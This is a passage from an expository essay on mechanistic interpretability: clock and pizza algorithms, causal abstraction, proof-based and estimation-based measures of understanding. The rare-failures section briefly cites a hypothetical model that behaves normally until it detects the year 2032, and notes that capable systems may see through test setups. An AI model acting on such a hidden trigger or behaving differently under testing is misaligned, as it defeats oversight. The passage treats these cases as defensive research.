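Barez and colleagues describe another theory, which treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, with weight decay favouring whichever gets its results with smaller weights. The theory predicted two effects that researchers then confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples. The other is "semi-grokking", in which the late jump reaches only partial accuracy.

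### The clock and the pizza

The account of the finished network was less secure than it looked. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and reported that some networks used a different one, which they called the pizza.

The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, all pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each of the other possible answers has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on or near, which is like working out which slice of a pizza it is in. The score for an answer *c* is

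|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. This distance is 0.97 for 2 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5, although both sums give 3. It is zero for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 even though the answers are different. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

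The researchers used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In a network whose attention mechanism always gave both numbers equal weight, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the inputs were. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. In a network with ordinary attention, the score didn't depend on distance in this way, so Zhong and colleagues classified it as a clock. They also found networks that ran several pizzas in parallel, and others that did not use circles at all.

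If they were right, someone who had fully explained one network could still be wrong about another that was trained on the same data and gave the same answers. The difference also matters in practice, because someone who knows that a network uses the pizza method with few circles can predict which sums it is likely to get wrong.

### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is much smaller than it seemed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks to an old theorem about remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the correct answer is the number where the groups overlap.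 Because 113 is prime, it can't be factored the way 91 can be factored into 7 and 13, so the groups are only approximate. Each group consists of numbers that are close together on its frequency's circle.

This description covers clocks, pizzas and networks with more layers. It also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers' experiments supported this. But it is more abstract than the accounts it unites and, unlike the pizza formula, doesn't predict which sums will be hard for a particular network.

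Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally. They trained hundreds of networks and downloaded the trained "clock" and "pizza" networks from the earlier study. In both, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The activations in the "clock" network also depended on how far apart the two numbers were, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza algorithm.

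If this is right, Nanda and colleagues were probably correct about the circles, the frequencies and how the waves line up at the answer, but wrong about how the network gets from two separate angles to their sum. Most of their interventions could not have revealed this mistake. Removing a frequency shows that the network needs it, but both algorithms need the same frequencies. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers had to look at something that differs between them, such as the effect of the distance between the inputs.

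### Competing explanations of card shuffles

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining rearrangements. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two of these rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Modular addition is another example, in which the operations are turns of a circle.

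Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn to combine the members of any finite group by using matrices (grids of numbers). Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and finds the member that matches the result. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the clock algorithm. The researchers supported this with much the same kinds of evidence as in the original study, including interventions. They also found that the matrices a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between training runs.

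Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case. A typical neuron checks whether a particular card ends up in a particular place. One shuffle moves the card to an intermediate place, and the other must move it from there to the final place. The neuron adds a number from each shuffle, such as 4 and −4, and these cancel if and only if the intermediate places match. With five cards and five places, 25 such checks are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

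Their interventions seemed to confirm this. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one shuffle reduced accuracy from almost 100% to zero, because they no longer cancelled the numbers from the other shuffle. Reversing the signs for both shuffles had no effect on accuracy. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own account equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They also tried Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using Stander's method, and the results went in the same direction as in Stander's experiments. So although the interventions could have refuted Stander's explanation, their results supported it only weakly.

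Wu and colleagues' explanation combines the two accounts. The networks do use the matrices, but each circuit uses them to move a small set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron swaps its corners. This explained why networks learn one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common kind and 100 for the other. They checked their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of the 100 networks they trained, but this worked for only about half of them.

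More recent results give the matrix account some support. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, conclude that networks learning to combine two members of a group in effect carry out an efficient form of matrix multiplication. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that, for any finite group, training almost always leads each neuron to specialise in one basic kind of matrix. They present this as an example of learning mechanics, the mathematical science of training that Simon and colleagues want to build. The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs and training on every pair. It strengthens the case that each neuron specialises, on which the earlier teams largely agreed, but doesn't show that every network in the dispute combined its neurons in the same way.

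### What makes the case easy

Mathematicians had studied all these tasks for centuries, so researchers had the unusual advantage of knowing which patterns to look for. Even so, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found no simple pattern of frequencies in networks that had learned modular multiplication. Writing each number as a power of one fixed number makes the pattern clear, because multiplying powers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 leaves the same remainder as 3² and 4 leaves the same remainder as 3⁴, so 2 × 4 becomes 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1. In these terms, the network adds exponents on a clock. A researcher who didn't know to do this might have concluded that the network had no tidy method.

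The networks were also tiny, and each did only one thing. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain 512 neurons, and they point out that larger models have more circuits and use them for much harder tasks. Circular methods also appear beyond such small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a single addition mechanism that Llama-3.1-8B reuses for ordinary sums, months and days of the week.

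Finally, the researchers could check every possible input. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers in Nanda's task and 14,400 pairs of shuffles of five cards. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has ten billion possible inputs just two pieces long. Stander and colleagues had all these advantages and still found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident in their conclusions.

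## Testing an explanation by matching the network to a simpler algorithm

The researchers who disagreed about modular addition and card shuffles all had evidence for their explanations, but much of it also fitted a rival explanation. They had no agreed standard for deciding whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The most developed proposal for such a standard is causal abstraction. Researchers who use it change the network and the algorithm in matching ways and check whether the two still give the same answers.

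### Information that a network never uses

The Othello researchers used interventions because a probe alone can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers using three neurons. One neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and the last holds the sum of all three. The output copies the last neuron and gives the other two a weight of zero.

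If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe would find the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, so a researcher might conclude that the network computes this sum and then adds the third number. But if the researcher changes the neuron that holds this sum from 3 to 100, the output is still 6.

The same problem arises with brains. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at. But only some of that activity predicts how the person classifies the object, according to research cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

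Researchers therefore have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses, but switching neurons off can also mislead them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons that mattered when a small language model chose between two possible capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing their activations with those from a question about a different country barely changed the preference, and their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the 12 neurons, but they apparently carried no information about the particular capital, even though the first test seemed to show that they did.

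Switching parts off can also make them look less important than they are, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss.

### Swapping a partial sum

Replacing activations with those from another input is usually more informative than deleting them. Suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, and someone proposes that it first adds two of them to get a partial sum and then adds the third. The proposal also has to specify which neurons hold the partial sum. Geiger and colleagues would test it like this:

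1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold the partial sum, which should now be 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the proposed algorithm by replacing its partial sum of 3 with 9. It now answers 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network also answers 12, it has passed one swap test. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs to swap between. The small network described above fails because swapping the neuron that holds the sum of the first two numbers leaves its answer at 6, and swapping the neuron that holds the total changes it to 15.

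Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. It needs a map τ, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the simplest version, each variable has its own group of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no group. The definition also needs a rule ω, which translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. If N is the network and A is the algorithm, then A is a causal abstraction of N when

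τ(result of running N with change *i*) = result of running A with change ω(*i*)

for every change *i* that ω can translate. In the example, *i* is the replacement of the recorded activations and ω(*i*) is setting the partial sum to 9. The match is often imperfect, so researchers report the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. They call this interchange intervention accuracy.

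Geiger, Lu and colleagues also used swap tests on BERT, an early language model they had trained to judge how two sentences were logically related. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT was right about 88% of the time, compared with 46% for a simpler network. The tests showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, while the simpler network did not. The researchers presented this as evidence that people can explain complex networks at a high level, which Lillicrap and Kording had doubted.

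### A perfect score that explains nothing

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the three-number sum on a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They trained it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested several algorithms at each layer. Up to the fourth layer, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added any of them. By the eleventh layer, they could swap only the total. In between, the algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted better than those that start with another pair, but it still fitted only partly.

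One algorithm, which adds all three numbers in a single step, scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. This is possible because a swap at those layers can carry over all three original numbers, which the model then adds as usual. The perfect score showed that the swapped activations contained everything the model needed for its answer, but it did not show how the model adds.

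An algorithm can also match perfectly because it leaves nothing out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A useful algorithm has to be simpler than the network and still specify some of the steps between input and output. Pîslar and colleagues found that these aims conflict with accuracy. They could raise accuracy by using different algorithms for different inputs, but then had to leave more inputs without a detailed explanation.

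### A map that can match anything

A network may spread one variable over many neurons that also hold other information. Researchers therefore often recombine the activations before a swap, for example by treating them as coordinates and rotating them. They use training to find the rotation that gives the best score. They also have to decide how complicated a recombination to allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their proof covers swaps between real inputs, which is the version researchers use in practice. It relies on five assumptions:

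- someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to stand for the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the correct answers.

These are fairly weak assumptions, though some networks violate them. Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute from them what the algorithm would do with that input. After a swap, the map can set the activations to values that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which the map fits the particular cases but captures nothing general.

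They also showed that researchers can find such maps by ordinary training. In one experiment, a network received four items and had to decide whether the first two had the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. With their most complex map, even a network with random weights matched a sensible algorithm on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The other experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. Untrained language models with 31 million to 410 million weights can't do this task. With a complex map, they still all matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, so the map must have supplied the ability.

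The maps also worked on sentences that the researchers had not used to train them, so the usual check for overfitting did not expose the problem. But the maps failed when the test sentences contained only new names, which suggests that they had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the models' activations.

### What could justify a limit

The obvious fix is to limit the map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with names, linear maps gave near-perfect matches only for a fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's improvement, as they should in a good test. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

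One reason to favour linear maps is that a neuron in the next layer also starts by multiplying and adding, so it can use linearly encoded information directly. In the Othello network, for example, adding a simple pattern to the activations was enough to change which player the network treated as owning a disc. But a network with several layers left can also use information in more complicated forms, and researchers have found some concepts that networks do not encode linearly. A test that allows only linear maps would miss these concepts, so it cannot establish that networks encode everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit that they cannot formally justify it.

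*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, in which researchers choose the map in advance instead of training it. They keep some activations unchanged and check whether a smaller network built from them behaves like the original. An untrained map can't learn the task, but it may miss information that the network spreads over many neurons.

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. If we allow any mapping from physical states to program steps, even a rock could count as running a program, because someone could label its successive states with the program's steps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note that such arguments convinced many philosophers to require more than a mapping. They suggest that generalisation and prediction offer the best way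 to approach the question of which mappings to allow.

This seems the most promising justification because it makes the choice of limit partly testable. Researchers can fix the limit before they see the results, apply the same method to an untrained copy of the network, and then test the map on new kinds of input, such as new names. If the map matches the trained network but not the untrained one, and still works on the new inputs, researchers have good reason to think it describes the network. But a different limit might pass the same checks and support a different algorithm.

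### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass even with a strict limit on the map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a network that computes XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

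Their network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, so they could try every circuit in it. They also searched the network for places where either of two proposed algorithms would pass every swap test.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical steps, on average | 536 |
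| Combinations of a circuit and an interpretation | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between the network and one of the two algorithms | 159 |

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions.

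These totals probably exaggerate the problem for more realistic tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so it offers few chances to rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. But larger networks have more places where an algorithm could fit, and the researchers rightly say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

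There is some evidence that different groups of neurons in a language model can each produce the same answer. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the hero could make three small language models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and found that, for the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. Across all the questions, replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites similar evidence from a larger model, Llama-2 7B, in which several circuits produce the answer in parallel.

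When two groups of neurons have the same effect, the network may use both, so they need not support rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Nodes A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0. The full network still outputs 1, because B is still 1, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. The only circuit that matches the network in every case contains both nodes.

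In this example, more interventions leave a single explanation. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would be enough.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

People tend to expect one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues attribute this partly to psychology, since people want a definite conclusion and find it unsettling when several incompatible explanations remain.

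On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. This is the ability account applied to the people who study the network. The weakness of this view is that people can control a network while understanding very little about it. Someone who knows which four neurons to change to switch the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba" can do so without knowing how the model gets from the film to the villain.

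Others think that understanding requires finding the algorithm the network really uses, a view closer to the internal-model account. They need stricter standards than current swap tests provide. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that researchers who leave out a component should show that it makes no difference. Another option is to require an explanation to pass many different kinds of test instead of getting a perfect score on one.

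It may also be impossible to reduce the explanations to one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use both, and few people would say this means they don't understand how a pendulum moves.

Woodward's question about what would happen if things had been different helps to separate harmless differences between explanations from harmful ones. If two explanations of a network imply the same answer to every such question, someone who knows either one can make the same predictions. If they imply different results for some intervention, at least one of them is wrong, and researchers have a reason to try that intervention. The clock and pizza explanations of modular addition differ in this way. Uniqueness therefore matters mainly when explanations imply different predictions that nobody has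 tested.

### Choosing between a rule and a table

The dispute over card shuffles partly prompted *Evaluating Explanations*, in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect standards from the philosophy of science that they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

To see how these standards work, suppose the network that adds three numbers has passed a swap test for the partial sum of the first two. It might calculate that sum with a general rule for addition, or look it up in a table of 100 stored answers, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Both explanations give the same partial sum for every input, so swapping partial sums can never distinguish them.

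| Standard | What makes an explanation better | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the results that researchers already have | Neither |
| Simplicity | It involves fewer things, or has a shorter description | Usually the rule |
| Unification | It connects many results instead of covering each separately | The rule |
| Accuracy on new cases | It predicts results that researchers did not have when they proposed it | The rule if the network can add pairs missing from its training, and the table if it can't |
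| Being hard to vary | No small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and simplicity | The rule, if some entries in the table are untested and could be dropped |
| Appeal to general laws | It follows from a principle about neural networks in general | Whichever such a principle supports |

Whether the rule is simpler than a table of 100 sums depends on how researchers measure simplicity. The rule has a shorter description. But if they count the things each explanation involves, the rule and the table could tie at one each. If they measure the shortest program that generates each explanation, the rule has only a small advantage, because a short program can print the whole table.

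Unification is also harder to measure than it sounds. For results *x*₁ to *xₙ* and an explanation E, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the formula

log [P(*x*₁, …, *xₙ* | E) / (P(*x*₁ | E) × … × P(*xₙ* | E))],

which is positive if E makes the results more probable together than it would if they were unrelated. A complete rule and a complete table both predict every result with certainty, so both score log 1 = 0. The formula can favour the rule only while some details are still unknown. If researchers know just that the network uses some simple rule, a few sums help them predict the rest. If they know just that it uses a table, each entry could be anything.

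Simplicity and unification can also favour the wrong explanation. Early in training, the simplest explanation of the modular addition network's correct answers on the training pairs was that it had learned to add, but testing it on pairs missing from the training data showed that it had not. Accuracy on new cases therefore deserves more weight than the other standards, at least for networks that may contain a patchwork of rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank such accuracy among the most important standards, together with simplicity and being hard to vary, and they recommend a method based on short proofs because it takes several standards into account.

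### Designing the next experiment

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience and propose six principles for moving from results to explanations. The principles don't rank explanations. They would lead researchers who can't choose between the rule and the table to check the following:

1. **Measurement:** whether the result still holds with other ways of swapping activations and scoring the answers.
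2. **Level:** whether the partial sum is in a few neurons or spread across many, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.
3. **Use:** whether the network uses the partial sum. The swap test has already shown this, so it supports both explanations equally.
4. **Role:** what the neurons that produce the partial sum do. Researchers could set the activations for the first number halfway between those for 3 and 4. A rule for addition might give a partial sum halfway between two answers, while a table would probably return one of its entries.
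5. **Organisation:** how the parts depend on one another. Removing one part of a table might spoil only 3 + 4, while removing part of a general rule should spoil many sums.
6. **Invariance:** whether the explanation still holds for other inputs, or for networks trained from different random weights.

Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to show why it is hard to identify a part's role. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately stops it from singing normally, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary effect occurs partly because the sudden silence disrupts other regions. Removing one part of an adding network could likewise spoil sums that the part doesn't compute, so the check on organisation needs several different interventions.

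Judging explanations by invariance favours those that hold for many networks, which are often more abstract. For example, the frequencies that networks learn for modular addition vary between training runs much more than their use of circles does. Hu and colleagues accept that several levels of description may each capture part of a mechanism.

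## Measuring understanding by proofs and by predictions

Simplicity, unification and the other standards for explanations leave a lot to a researcher's judgement. Two groups have tried to replace some of that judgement with measurements that don't depend on whether anyone finds an explanation satisfying. One group uses an explanation to prove how accurate a network is, and measures the length of the proof. The other uses an explanation to estimate a network's average output, and compares the estimate with one made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing.

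### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is is to run it on every input and count the right answers. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. This proof is exact, but it requires no understanding of how the network works.

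The researchers worked out how the network works. It pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one lower, and then copies what it attends to. If the input is 5, 20, 31 and 32, about 77% of the attention goes to 32 and nearly all the rest to 31, so the network answers 32. The task is harder when several numbers are just below the largest. With three 31s and one 32, only about 53% of the attention goes to 32.

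To shorten the proof, the researchers had to justify skipping some inputs. They proved that a network of this design must get a complicated input right if it gets certain simpler ones right. For the input 32, 20, 5 and 31, the simpler ones contain only 32, 31 and either 20 or 5. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For an even shorter proof, they treat all the numbers well below the largest together and assume the worst case for them. This loses little accuracy if the network gives those numbers little attention.

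| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

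The last column gives roughly how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the assumptions behind the proof are right. This count falls as the proofs get shorter, which supports the idea that a short proof requires understanding. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they also did not fully understand how the network copies.

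Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. They turn the explanation into a program that reads the weights and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Since the program has to be valid for any weights, a false explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one. This is an advantage over causal abstraction, where a flexible enough map can make the wrong algorithm match perfectly.

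The method also works when there are far too many inputs to check. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about a billion trillion times as much computing as training GPT-3. The second proof in the table, adapted to 20 numbers, took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The measure is difficult to use because it consists of two numbers, the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee, and shortening a proof tends to weaken its guarantee. The proofs that used the most understanding gave the weakest guarantees, because they simplified the network more. It is fairer to compare proofs of the same length. Some short proofs assumed that attention depends only on a number's size, and they guaranteed more for networks where this was closer to true. Even so, a guarantee of 70% seems to understate the understanding of people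 who can correctly explain, in one sentence, how the network finds the largest number.

### Why small errors add up

A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and adding the worst cases of separate parts can give a total worse than any that can occur. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to a score and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that uses the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it only guarantees a total of at least −10. This amounts to assuming that *y* is 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without a longer proof by avoiding this mistake where they could.

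The network's attention scores come from multiplying four grids of numbers, each of which is a simple pattern plus small errors. Simplifying the final product introduced only a small error. But when the researchers simplified the grids separately and assumed the worst about how their errors combined, the largest possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

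The error bounds that can be proved get looser as networks grow. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up to about 1, but the worst case is 100. A proof has to carry that worst case into the next layer. If it overstates the error a hundredfold at each layer, it overstates it a millionfold after three. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If they are right, someone could understand a large network's algorithm quite well and still prove very little about it.

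They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of seeking guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) funded their work and has made such estimation its main line of research.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a method that uses the network's structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle.

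Let M(θ, *c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *x* is a random input and *c* is a randomly chosen context, which works like a question about the network. The principle holds that for every network design M there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
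2. Its squared error, averaged over *c*, is no larger than that of 1/ε² random runs:
   E_*c*[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[M(θ, *c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(M(θ, *c*, *x*))].
3. It is "mechanistic", which means roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The right-hand side of the formula is the expected squared error of an average over sampled runs. If the output is 0 or 1 equally often, its variance is 0.25, so the average of 10,000 runs has an expected squared error of 0.25/10,000 and is typically off by about 0.005. Without the context *c*, there would be only one question about each network, and the explanation could simply contain the answer.

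In a simple case, a program reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, but only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are 1,024 patterns of 10 bits, and the program outputs 1 for 502 of them, or about 49%. Telling this from 50% by random sampling takes about 10,000 runs. An estimator given the explanation that only the first 10 bits matter can run the program on all 1,024 patterns and get the exact answer.

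If there is time for only 512 patterns, the estimator tries those and assumes that half of the others give 1. Suppose 240 of the 512 do. Its estimate is (240 + 256)/1,024, or 48.4%. Treating the 512 patterns as representative would give 240/512, or 46.9%. The advantage is modest here, which is partly why *Competing with sampling* proposes only that structure can match sampling in general. According to the paper, the advantage should be much larger on trained networks, because training gives them more structure.

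The third condition is the weak point because nobody has defined "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, offers the rule that an estimator must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. It may still try individual inputs, even random ones, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to other inputs.

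### Failures too rare to sample

Random runs are least useful for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs on one input in a billion, a million runs have a 0.1% chance of showing it, and even a billion runs have a 37% chance of missing it. A model with that failure rate that handles a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. Deliberate tests may not help much either. AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, points out that a capable system is unlikely to be fooled by situations set up to tempt it.

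Knowing which conditions produce such a failure can let us estimate its rate. In a version of an example from Neyman and colleagues, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is one in a billion. About 100,000 runs would show each condition roughly 100 times, enough for a decent estimate of how often each holds, but would almost certainly never show the failure itself.

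The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the failure rate would be one in a thousand, a million times higher than estimated. The estimator therefore needs a structural reason to treat them as independent, such as that each depends on a different part of the input. A model that had learned to behave badly in special circumstances could violate this assumption. *Low probability estimation*, which describes work by Jacob Hilton's team at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

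Like testing, training is limited to the examples it draws, so it does not discourage a very harmful event that never comes up in them. The researchers hope to train networks directly against a structural estimate of how often the event would happen, so that a network could learn to avoid something it had never done.

### Networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random weights. They calculated each estimate from the network's weights, without running the network.

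For example, suppose a neuron's incoming total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero. Calculus gives its exact average activation, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from averaging 10,000 random runs would typically be off by 0.006. The method does this calculation for a whole layer, uses the results to describe the totals that reach the next layer, and repeats the process up to the output. It tracks means, variances and correlations, and versions that use more computation also track how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

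The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough accuracy target, their best method needs less computing than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial. In experiments with 256 ordinary neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

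The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers gave it about as much computing as 5,695 random runs and had it estimate how often an output would cross a high threshold. Its typical error was under 30% for events expected only about once in 100 times that many runs. Random sampling with the same amount of computing usually finds no such events, and when it finds one, it overestimates the probability about a hundredfold.

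### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Training can create unusual patterns in the activations, and this method ignores them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the missing inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

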